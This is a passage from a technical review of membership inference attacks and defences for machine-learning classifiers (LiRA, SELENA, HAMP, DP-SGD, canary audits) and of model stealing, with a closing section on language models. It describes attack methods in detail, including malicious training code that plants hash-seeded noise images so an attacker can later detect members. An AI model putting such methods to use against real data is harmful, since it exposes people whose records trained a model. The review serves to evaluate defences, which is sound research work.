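$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 0.00001, the limit at ε = 1 is 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.27%. Among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attacker who wrongly accuses 10 people can therefore expect to identify at most 27 members. At ε = 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2,981 and the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%. At this false-positive rate, the formula sets no limit once ε passes about 6.9, yet Mokhtari and colleagues list 8 among the values that researchers usually consider.

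Differential privacy also limits an attack's balanced accuracy. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a tight bound on the difference between the attack's true and false positive rates, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. This allows a balanced accuracy of up to 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. Even the limit at ε = 1 is higher than the balanced accuracy of any attack that Tang and colleagues ran against SELENA.

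Real attacks usually do much worse than the bound allows. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Purchase100 with ε = 100, and an attack at a false-positive rate of 5% identified under 9% of members. The attack was basic, and a stronger one might have found more.

In their 2026 comparison of attacks, Chen and colleagues found that DP-SGD on CIFAR-100 lowered LiRA's balanced accuracy from 74.2% to 52.0%, but that of a simple confidence-threshold attack only from 81.9% to 70.3%. The threshold attack identified 3.06% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. By the formula above, this requires ε to be at least about 3.4, though the estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold using the true membership labels.

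### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy falls most when a developer trains a model from scratch with a small ε. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) gives 56.4% as the best DP-SGD result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with over 95% for ordinary training. The paper's own method reaches 82.96% at the same ε, but protects only the training images, not their labels. On ImageNet, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports 39.2% as the best result from scratch, even at ε = 8.

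Starting from a model pretrained on public data helps a great deal. *DP-MicroAdam* reached 83.6% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8 by fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet without privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Mokhtari and colleagues also warn that such results may overstate the method's benefit, because CIFAR and ImageNet both show everyday objects, while hospital scans may not resemble any public dataset.

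Differential privacy also lowers the accuracy of language models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model sorted news by topic with 90.1% accuracy when fine-tuned without privacy and 77.1% when fine-tuned at ε = 8. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3%. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that its language model, trained with differential privacy from the start, is also still less useful than models trained without it.

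The loss may affect some users more than others. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. One likely reason is that clipping shortens the largest gradients, which often come from unusual records, so the model learns less about small groups.

Adding less noise in DP-SGD preserves more accuracy, but the privacy guarantee soon becomes meaningless. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), low-noise settings gave values of ε between 3.25 million and 115 million. Training with little or no noise can still weaken attacks. In a Purchase100 test by Chen and Pattabiraman, clipping without noise lowered the attack's true-positive rate from 14.37% to 3.86% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. With little or no noise, DP-SGD is an empirical defence like the others, and HAMP did better in the same test.

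## Do the membership defences hold under stronger tests?

SELENA, HAMP and RelaxLoss did well in the papers that introduced them, but those papers mostly measured an attack's average success over a whole dataset. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested these three and two other defences with attacks on the records that are easiest to expose. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks identified between 28.5% and 74.1% of the members among those records. DP-SGD protected them far better at similar model accuracy, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

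### What an average leaves out

Balanced accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attack that finds 5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a balanced accuracy of only about 52.5%, yet 98% of those it flags are members. The best attacks on SELENA reach a balanced accuracy of 54% to 58%, which is high enough to allow such harm.

Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, as the HAMP paper did, fixes part of the problem. But that rate is still an average over everyone in the data. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular record was in the training data and 0 otherwise, and ignores all other records. For a test set $D$, any attack on it satisfies

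$$\text{true-positive rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records, the last term is 0.002%, so the defence looks almost perfectly private, although one person has no privacy at all. If the tester adds more records, the defence looks even more private.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, judges each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many shadow models, about half of them with the record and half without it. Each model gives the record a score, for example the logarithm of how much more probable its label is than the runner-up. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from the rest. If the victim's score is $s$, the attack calculates

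$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

and accuses the record of being a member if the ratio is above a threshold. An invented example shows why this helps.

| Record | Scores if trained on it (mean, spread) | Scores if not (mean, spread) | Victim's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 4, 1 | −3, 1.5 | 2 | 53 |
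| Ordinary image | 6, 1 | 5.5, 1 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The victim is much more confident about the ordinary image, so an attack with one threshold for all records would flag that image first. But any good model would be confident about it. A model that has not seen the mislabelled image would hardly ever predict its wrong label, so even moderate confidence in that label is strong evidence that the victim trained on the image.

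### Finding the records most at risk

Aerni and colleagues measured how unevenly the risk falls across images, using 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. That many models let them calculate a separate true-positive rate for every image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the usual calculation over the whole dataset gave a true-positive rate of 4%, but the rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%. The images at greatest risk included a bird sitting on a car, a boat on land and people labelled as a truck.

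Training 20,000 models for each defence would be impractical, so the researchers used canaries, which are records inserted into the training data to stand in for the most vulnerable ones. They trained 64 models, each with a random half of 500 canaries in its training data, and attacked each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

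The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of canaries. The 500 most exposed natural images would have given a rate of 63%, because the risk falls off quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels came close to the worst case's 99.9%. Canaries also have to differ from each other. If a tester inserted hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. Random wrong labels avoid this because they contain no pattern to learn.

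### Five defences and their weak points

Aerni and colleagues left out adversarial regularisation and MemGuard because earlier attacks had already got around them. Besides SELENA, HAMP and RelaxLoss, they tested two methods that researchers had not designed mainly against membership inference:

- Data-free distillation trains a teacher on the private data and a generator to make synthetic images, then trains a student only on those images and the teacher's soft labels. Some researchers had argued that it was private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals.
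- Self-supervised learning first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into features, without using labels. It learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. A simple classifier then learns the labels from these features.

The researchers tuned the defences' privacy settings where they could, while keeping accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88% or more. They designed new attacks for two of the defences. HAMP scrambles the probabilities but keeps the order of the classes, so the attack on it ignored the probabilities. It queried the model with 18 shifted or flipped versions of each image, noted which ones were labelled correctly, and used the shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers indicate a member. The attack on self-supervised learning measured how similar the encoder's features were for two altered versions of an image. This requires access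 to the encoder, which an ordinary user of the classifier would not have.

The researchers tested RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation with the standard LiRA attack. They also chose different canaries where wrong labels would not work. A self-supervised encoder never sees labels and can't memorise a wrong one, so they inserted ImageNet photographs instead, each from a different class.

The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The rates for ordinary images are from Aerni and colleagues' own runs of LiRA, not from the papers that proposed the defences. SimCLR and MoCo are two ways of training the encoder.

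| Defence | Accuracy | Members found, ordinary images | Members found, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |

Data-free distillation leaked the least on ordinary images but almost the most on canaries. Its student never saw a private image or a wrong label, yet the attack still found 72.2% of the mislabelled members, presumably because the teacher's soft labels contained information about them. Aerni and colleagues left the exact cause for later work. The result raises doubts about DMP, which also trains its student on a private teacher's soft labels, although DMP chooses its reference records to limit this kind of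 leak.

HAMP performed best of the five defences, but much of its protection came from scrambling the model's outputs. When Aerni and colleagues removed that step and attacked the trained model directly with LiRA, they identified more than twice as many canaries as they had with the label-only attack. They suspect that a label-only attack using more computation would close the gap. HAMP's training alone had done much better in its creators' Purchase100 test.

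### How a neighbour gives a record away in SELENA

SELENA has a known weakness with near-duplicates because, on average, six of the ten sub-models that label a record will have trained on its near-duplicate. Aerni and colleagues expected the worst leaks when one of the two records is also mislabelled.

Suppose the training data contains a picture of a bird wrongly labelled "airplane" and a nearly identical picture with the correct label. If the six sub-models that trained on the first picture all classify the second as an airplane, the second picture gets a soft label that is 60% "airplane". The student learns this label and makes a similar prediction for the first picture. Without the mislabelled bird in the data, the student would be unlikely to classify either picture as an airplane.

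Wrong labels alone raised the attack's true-positive rate on SELENA from 6.8% to 13.8%. To make stronger canaries, the researchers duplicated images and mislabelled one of each pair, which raised the rate to 52.7%. They added each image in a pair to the training data independently, so a mislabelled image's duplicate was present only half of the time, and the attack found nearly all of the mislabelled images it could find. In a harsher test, every model's training data contained a second copy of each mislabelled image with the same wrong label, and the rate reached 99.7%. The researchers call this test not entirely realistic because it resembles an attacker tampering with the data.

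Attacks on the ensemble itself also tested this explanation. Querying the ensemble with a mislabelled image did no better than guessing, as the proof predicts. Querying it with the training image most similar to the mislabelled one revealed about as much as attacking the finished student. SELENA's second stage sends every training record to the ensemble, including these similar images, and so passes the leak on to the student.

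Tang and colleagues had expected such pairs to be rare. Aerni and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 and found some real ones, including a bird that closely resembles another bird mislabelled "airplane", and they argue that one example is enough if the aim is to protect everyone. Both may be right about CIFAR-10, where few people would be at risk. Hospital data may contain more such pairs, since some diagnoses are wrong.

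### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

None of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues examined had been compared with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Researchers usually add enough noise in DP-SGD to guarantee a moderate level of privacy, such as ε = 8, which lowers accuracy. The other defences offer no guarantee, so it is fairer to drop this requirement for DP-SGD too and measure how well it resists real attacks.

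Aerni and colleagues did this with recent improvements to the method, such as averaging each gradient over several altered versions of an image and averaging the weights over training. They attacked the resulting models with LiRA and three kinds of canary, and reported the most successful combination.

| DP-SGD setting | Accuracy | Members found, ordinary images | Members found, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
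| Medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| High accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The first setting has an ε above 3,000 and the second above $10^8$, so neither guarantee rules out anything. Yet DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP at about the same accuracy. The high-accuracy version was more accurate than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both self-supervised models, and still leaked less than any of them. It used about as much compute as the least compute-intensive defences in the study.

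The comparison is less clear at the highest accuracies. Gaining less than one more point of accuracy raised DP-SGD's leakage to 63.2%, compared with 52.7% for SELENA, which was also more accurate. An owner who insists on 93% accuracy can't get it from this version of DP-SGD, but SELENA's leakage at that level is too high for sensitive data. It may be impossible to combine such high accuracy with low leakage. Aerni and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman's proof that when data contain many rare cases, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible.

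DP-SGD may also have had an easier test than HAMP and the self-supervised models, which were tested with attacks designed for them. DP-SGD was tested with LiRA, because the researchers knew of no better attack on the finished model. That cannot explain the whole difference, since RelaxLoss and SELENA were also tested with LiRA.

### When the attacker supplies the training code

All these tests assume that the developer ran the defence as its inventors wrote it. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, consider a developer who downloads training code from an attacker. The attacker never sees the data or the training, and can only query the finished model. This scenario is plausible, since more than 64% of participants in a survey they cite admitted using outside code without inspecting it.

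The malicious code adds a secret partner for every training record:

1. It computes a hash of the record, a number that changes completely if the record changes at all.
2. It uses the hash as the seed for an image of random noise.
3. It trains the model on the noise image as well as the record.

To test whether a record was in the training data, an attacker recreates the record's noise image and queries the model with it. Noise has no features to generalise from, so the model can be confident about the image only if it memorised that image. At first the attack worked only moderately well, because the model's normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages over each batch, could not suit both photographs and noise. The attack therefore adds a second set of these layers, and the model uses each image's mean and spread to route noise images to that set.

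Chen and Pattabiraman then put SELENA into the malicious code. On CIFAR-10, a standard LiRA audit identified only 1.72% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 12.46% without SELENA. The attacker, by querying the noise images, identified 99.73%. SELENA had softened the labels of the real records, but the code could still give the noise images labels with 99% confidence.

Any defence that changes labels or adds a term to the loss leaves room for a second, hidden term, so the problem is not really specific to SELENA's design. DP-SGD limits the hidden term too, because it clips the gradients from every part of the loss. Clipping without noise cut the attacker's rate to 4.74%, but accuracy fell by 14 points. A less drastic precaution would be to alter every record slightly before training, so that its hash no longer matches the one the attacker computes. The ordinary test can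 mislead auditors, since it gave a very good score to a model that leaked nearly everything.

### Cheaper attacks and leaks without much overfitting

LiRA takes a lot of computation, and researchers often run it with fewer shadow models than it needs. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (IMIA; Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by training the attacker's models to copy the victim. Ordinary shadow models are trained without any information about the victim, so their scores for a record vary widely and the attacker has to train hundreds of them to average out the variation. IMIA trains each model to match the victim's outputs on the attacker's own data. This produces an "out" model, which behaves as the victim would on records outside its training set. A little more training on selected records, using their true labels, turns it into an "in" model.

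The attack then compares the victim's score $s$ with the average scores of the two groups:

$$\Lambda = (s - \bar s_{\text{out}})^2 - (s - \bar s_{\text{in}})^2$$

If the averages are −1 and 3 and the victim's score is 2, the result is 9 − 1 = 8, which suggests a member. IMIA used 10 pairs of models and LiRA used 256 shadow models, so on CIFAR-10 IMIA took about 7 hours and LiRA took 142. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for undefended models. Some attackers have to train their models before they know which records they will be asked about, while others can train on those records.

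| Data | LiRA, trained in advance | IMIA, trained in advance | LiRA, trained on the records | IMIA, trained on the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94% | 3.42% | 2.60% | 3.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.71% | 7.32% | 18.03% | 19.82% |
| Purchase100 | 0.06% | 9.54% | 11.33% | 16.57% |

IMIA's improvement is largest for attackers who prepare in advance, which is the more realistic case. Aerni and colleagues gave their attacker access to models trained on the canaries, so IMIA might raise their figures only somewhat. But because of IMIA, a defence can no longer rely on the amount of computation LiRA needs to deter attackers.

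Du and colleagues also tried IMIA on DP-SGD. Clipping alone reduced the attack's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 3.42% to 1.57%, and adding a small amount of noise reduced it to 0.32%. But the model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 81.5% with clipping and to 49.8% with the added noise. Aerni and colleagues' versions of DP-SGD reached 88% to 91% accuracy with noise, so much of this loss probably comes from the network and settings rather than DP-SGD itself.

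Preventing overfitting is often the first advice for reducing membership leakage. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) examined the leakage that remains after overfitting is reduced. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Accuracy on new images rose from 87.9% to 91.8%, but the attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate at the best threshold) fell only from 22.1% to 15.4%. The most exposed images were unusual for their class, such as a cat behind a red net, and the model often relied on irrelevant details like the net to classify them.

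The model still classified 99.85% of its training images correctly, so calling it "not overfitted" is questionable. The finding nevertheless agrees with that of Aerni and colleagues on where the risk lies, although Khalil and colleagues used much simpler attacks.

The choice of attack can also change the conclusion, so an owner learns little from a single low-compute attack that finds little leakage. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison on CIFAR-100, an attack that predicts a separate threshold for each record had a balanced accuracy of 80.5%, but found only 0.24% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another attack, which compares each record with many others, had a lower balanced accuracy of 75.3% but found 9.44% of members at the same false-positive rate. LiRA did worse than simple confidence thresholds on both measures, but that ranking needs some caution because the comparison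 used only five shadow models, whereas Aerni and colleagues used 63 and Du and colleagues used 256.

### Replies and newer defences

Canaries are artificial, and real data may contain few records as exposed as a mislabelled duplicate. Aerni and colleagues accept that their canaries are educated guesses, and they ran all their tests on CIFAR-10, so the figures could be quite different for medical or shopping records. They also gave the attacker nearly all the training data, though a control experiment suggested this made little difference. A hospital needs the average figure across all its patients to estimate how many an attack would expose, but a patient with an unusual condition needs the worst-case figure.

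Chen and Pattabiraman, who created HAMP, have since become less optimistic about defences of this type. In their 2025 paper on malicious code, they rate the groups of defences that include HAMP as offering weak protection with a small loss of accuracy, and DP-SGD as offering strong protection with a large loss. They also report that altering the outputs, as HAMP does, did not stop their attack.

The papers that proposed the newer defences covered here do not include an equivalent test. Khalil and colleagues suggest moving a model's output for an unusual record towards the typical output for its predicted class. This cut the attacker's advantage on their regularised model from 15.4% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy. But they measured only the attacker's average success. Their defence also leaves the predicted label unchanged, so the label-only attack that worked on HAMP might work here too.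 MIST aims to protect unusual records, but Li, Li and Ribeiro measured its leakage over whole datasets, so a few records could remain fully exposed without this showing in their figures.

SEDMA and KCD look vulnerable to the same near-duplicates as SELENA. In SEDMA, a mislabelled record and its near-duplicate fall in different parts of the data six times in seven. When they do, 10 of the 20 combined models that label the duplicate were trained on the mislabelled record. KCD is more exposed, because when the two records fall in different parts, the single sub-model that labels the duplicate was trained on all the other parts, including the one that contains the mislabelled record.

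## Does protection against one attack weaken protection against the other?

Protection against one attack can weaken protection against the other. Adversarial training, which some researchers have proposed as a defence against theft, makes a model leak considerably more about who was in its training data. DP-SGD and distillation reduce membership leakage but do little to stop theft. Theft can also help membership inference, because a stolen copy can reveal records that only the victim model trained on.

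### Robustness fitted around the training records

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference on classifiers trained with six defences against adversarial examples. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three were verified defences, which calculate an upper limit on the loss for any input change within the budget and train the model to lower that limit.

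One attack applied a threshold to the model's confidence. Another, designed for robust models, first altered the record to make the model misclassify it, then applied a threshold to the altered version. The researchers used whichever thresholds worked best. The table gives the better attack's accuracy under ordinary training and under standard adversarial training.

| Data and training | Accuracy, new images | Accuracy, altered training images | Accuracy, altered new images | Attack's accuracy |
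|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 98.3% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Faces, adversarial | 96.7% | 99.0% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 92.2% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 90.9% | 96.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

This happens because adversarial training teaches the model to keep its label steady in a small region around each training image, but much of this steadiness does not extend to new images, as the middle columns show. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who altered each record and labelled it a member if the model still classified it correctly would be right 74.7% of the time. Altering records this way requires the model's weights, but the simple confidence attack reached 74.9% using only the model's answers.

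Two further CIFAR-10 experiments support this explanation. When Song and colleagues used adversarial examples for only half of the training images, the attack's accuracy was 67.2%. When they used them for every image, with a quarter of the usual budget, it was 66.5%. They also retrained the models without selected images, which changed the robust model's confidence on those images more than the ordinary model's.

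The three verified defences had mixed effects. One raised the attack's accuracy on faces to 76.1%, the highest for that dataset, but all three lowered it to between 51% and 53% on Fashion-MNIST. Those Fashion-MNIST models classified fewer than 90% of their own training images correctly, so they had not fitted the data closely enough to leak much. A verified CIFAR-10 model trained on a fifth of the images, few enough for it to fit, again leaked more than an ordinary model.

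Song and colleagues left open whether making a model more robust always makes it less private, but one of their experiments suggests that it doesn't have to. They added a penalty that made the Fashion-MNIST model treat altered and unaltered images more alike. The model's accuracy on altered new images rose from 68.1% to 78.7%, while the membership inference attack's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, close to guessing. The model's accuracy on ordinary new images fell by four points.

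### A stronger attack and a partial exception

These experiments used simple thresholds and measured average success. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the comparison with LiRA, using 128 models for each training method. They wanted an attack that finds the records a model has memorised. The memorisation score of a record $(x, y)$ in a dataset $D$ is

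$$\text{mem}(x,y) = \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } D}\big[f(x)=y\big] - \Pr_{f \text{ trained on } D \text{ without } (x,y)}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

If 95% of the models trained on a record label it correctly, but only 20% of the models not trained on it do, the record's score is 0.75. Simple confidence attacks did worst on the records with the highest scores, while LiRA did well on them.

The table gives the model's accuracy on altered images and the share of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. TRADES trains the model to give similar answers to an image and its altered version. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) alters both the images and the weights during training, so that the model does not depend on precise weight values.

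| Training | CIFAR-10, altered images | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, altered images | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

Standard adversarial training nearly tripled the share of training images that membership inference identified on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues found that this training made models memorise many images that ordinary models do not, but had little effect on images that were already highly exposed.

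AWP is a partial exception. Models trained with it were more robust than models given standard adversarial training and leaked much less, though still more than ordinary models. One likely reason is that AWP models fitted their training images less closely. On CIFAR-100, they classified 85.3% of the training images correctly, compared with 99.5% for models given standard adversarial training. They were also more accurate than those models on new images.

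Adversarial training is a poor choice for an owner whose only concern is theft. Its effect on copying is small, and Khaled and colleagues even found that it helped the thief. The increase in membership leakage is larger and much better established. An owner who needs robustness for its own sake could use AWP to limit the leakage.

### Can a copy reveal its victim's training data?

A stolen copy trains on the victim model's answers to other inputs, not on the victim's private records. Developers who distil models for privacy rely on the same separation. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether it protects private data by attacking students whose teachers had trained on such data. They note that their results also apply to model stealing, where the victim is the teacher and the copy is the student, although they did not run a stealing attack.

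In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the teacher trained on 30,000 images and labelled 14,725 others for the student. The researchers first removed near-duplicates so that the student would not see a close copy of a private image. To attack the student, they trained many teachers with and without each private image, distilled each teacher into a student, and used those students to set up LiRA.

Distillation lowered the attack's average success but barely protected some records. For 5% of the private images, the attack's accuracy was less than 8 percentage points lower than when attacking the teacher directly. For the same share of records, the drop was less than 5 points on Purchase100 and less than 4 on Texas100. Records that were easy to expose in the teacher also tended to be easy to expose in the student.

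To find out how the information got through, the researchers designed an attack that uses only the teacher's answers to the student's images. For a private record $j$, it looks at the score $s_i$ that the teacher gives to record $j$'s class on each student image $i$, and multiplies the evidence:

$$\Lambda_j = \prod_i \frac{p^{\text{in}}_{j,i}(s_i)}{p^{\text{out}}_{j,i}(s_i)}$$

The two densities describe the scores from models trained with and without record $j$. The attack keeps only the images whose scores change most when record $j$ is added to the training data. If the scores on ten images each multiply the odds of membership by only 1.2, together they multiply the odds by about 6.

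The attack inferred with 73% accuracy whether a private image of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data, using the student's predictions on ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the teacher's predicted probability that they were birds.

Attacking the student worked better than attacking the teacher's answers directly, even though the student cannot, in principle, contain more information about the private data than those answers do. This may be because training combined many weak signals from the answers. An attacker with a copy can also send it unlimited queries without the owner noticing.

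Copying the model first could defeat defences that recognise private records in queries. MIAShield, for example, leaves out the sub-model trained on the queried image. An attacker who queries only other images to make the copy would still get votes from the sub-model trained on the private image, and could then test that image on the copy. This is an inference from how MIAShield works, not a measured result.

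The risk should be lower for many real thefts. Jagielski and colleagues took the student model's training images from the same dataset as the private ones, and leakage rose when the two sets contained near-duplicates. A thief who sends unrelated photographs, or who sees only hard labels, would probably copy less information about the private images. The attacker also needs enough similar data to train many models that imitate the victim.

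Self-distillation offers little protection by itself. Jagielski and colleagues found that relying more on the teacher's labels made membership inference slightly more successful, but Li and colleagues found that self-distillation helped slightly, reducing the share of members identified from 8.2% to 7.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 28.7% on CIFAR-100. SELENA's protection therefore probably comes mainly from choosing, for each record, sub-models that were not trained on it, a design that Jagielski and colleagues did not attack.

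### Do membership defences make a model harder to copy?

In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran model stealing and membership inference attacks on the same models, using five network architectures and four image datasets. The attacker stealing the model knew its architecture, had images of the same kind as the model's training data and received soft labels. Liu, Wen and colleagues also tested DP-SGD and distillation as defences. Both reduced membership inference, DP-SGD generally by more, but neither was effective against stealing.

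Among undefended models, those that leaked more about membership were harder to steal, with a correlation of −0.821 between the two attacks' success. For one architecture, the stolen copy's fidelity was 92.7% when the victim classified Fashion-MNIST images and 52.4% when it classified STL10, a harder set of photographs. Membership inference was much more successful on STL10.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to overfitting, which helps a membership attacker and hinders a thief. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect other risks, explains that an overfitted victim model makes more mistakes on new inputs and so gives the thief worse labels. A membership defence that reduces overfitting might therefore help a thief. But the correlation is across models trained on different datasets, and differences in task difficulty alone could produce it. It does not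 show what happens when an owner adds a defence to one model.

Membership defences probably do little against theft. A thief wants the patterns that many records share, since those determine the answers to most new inputs, while a membership attacker looks for traces of individual records. DP-SGD is designed to hide those traces and keep the shared patterns, so a good DP-SGD model still has most of what a thief wants. If the noise DP-SGD adds makes the victim less accurate, the copy will probably be less accurate too, as with adversarial training.

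The same reasoning suggests that SELENA would not prevent copying. Its final model learned from another model's soft labels, and a thief would only be repeating that step. HAMP might make copying somewhat harder because it replaces the probabilities and preserves only the ranking of the classes, but a thief could still train on the top label. These are predictions, since the papers that proposed SELENA and HAMP tested them against membership inference, not theft.

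DP-SGD's privacy guarantee extends to stolen copies of a model, so a copy can reveal no more about a private record than the victim's ε allows. Even when ε is too large for that guarantee to mean much, the empirical protection should carry over, because the copy can only learn about private records from what the victim's outputs reveal.

### When the owner needs the leak

Some methods of proving model theft depend on the signals that membership defences remove. Duddu and colleagues describe dataset inference, in which an owner tests whether a suspected copy responds differently to the victim's training records than to other data. The test combines weak evidence from many records, so it can work even when no single record is conclusive. If the victim responded the same way to members and non-members, the test would have less evidence to combine.

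Other ownership tests use adversarial examples that fool both the victim model and its copies. These tests work less well on robust models, so adversarial training can also make theft harder to prove.

Membership inference on the copy's own training data might be a better test for an owner who uses a membership defence. The owner has a record of the thief's queries and can check whether the suspected copy was trained on them. In a related experiment, Jagielski and colleagues identified up to about 1% of a student's training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even without access to the actual teacher. At those rates, 10,000 recorded queries would produce about 100 matches, compared with 10 expected by chance. This would be strong evidence overall, although most individual queries would go undetected.

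### Testing one model against both attacks

A defence meant to stop both attacks has to pass both tests with the same trained weights. Separate results for a version tuned for privacy and a version tuned against theft would be weak evidence that any single model an owner could deploy resists both. The stealing test should include a thief who uses only hard labels and starts from a pretrained model, and report the copy's accuracy and fidelity alongside the victim's accuracy. The membership test should cover the most exposed records, as Aerni and colleagues did with canaries, and include attacks on the stolen copies as well as the victim.

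Each defence also needs to be tested with a membership attack designed around it. Song and colleagues' attack on altered records worked because adversarial training had created a new difference between members and non-members. Some theft defences might do the same. MeCo, for example, trains the victim to give steady answers under random changes to its own training images. If the answers are less steady on new images, an attacker could repeat a query and treat a steady answer as a sign of membership. DNF trains the network so that genuine images leave it late, so response times might also reveal membership. Both are inferences that an experiment could check.

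A joint defence should improve on an undefended model trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting, not just on one trained without them. Jebreel (2026) argues in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests overstated LiRA's success by attacking overconfident models and setting thresholds with data that a real attacker would not have. LiRA was less effective against models trained to limit overfitting, and its positive membership predictions were less reliable.

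Combining two existing defences may not be enough, because they can interfere with each other. *SoK* reports that DP-SGD can move training records closer to the decision boundary, which makes adversarial examples easier to find, although one study it cites found that well-chosen settings can avoid this. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) combines differential privacy and adversarial robustness in one method and tests it against membership inference, but model stealing would need a separate test.

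*ML-Doctor* shows that a joint test is practical, but its results predate LiRA and many of the stealing attacks that use pretrained models or generated images. Waheed and colleagues' AMULET library makes such comparisons easier to repeat.

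## Do these defences carry over to large language models?

Some of the ideas behind these defences carry over to large language models, but most of the methods do not. A language model outputs text rather than one of a few classes, and training one can be too expensive to repeat for dozens of sub-models. Researchers have fine-tuned language models so that copies trained on their answers perform worse, but have tested this mainly against thieves who use the answers as received. Two defences against membership inference did well on fine-tuned language models, but several of the attacks used to test them barely work even on unprotected models.

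### When the answer is a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000, and picks one. A thief who receives an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ can train a copy $C_\phi$ directly on the text:

$$\min_\phi \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log C_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

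Each token in a model's answer acts as a hard label, so a 1,000-token answer supplies 1,000 labels. If the model writes out its reasoning, the copy also learns the intermediate steps. Some defences, such as the one in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026), alter only the probabilities that a copy learns from, so they do not affect a thief who sees only text.

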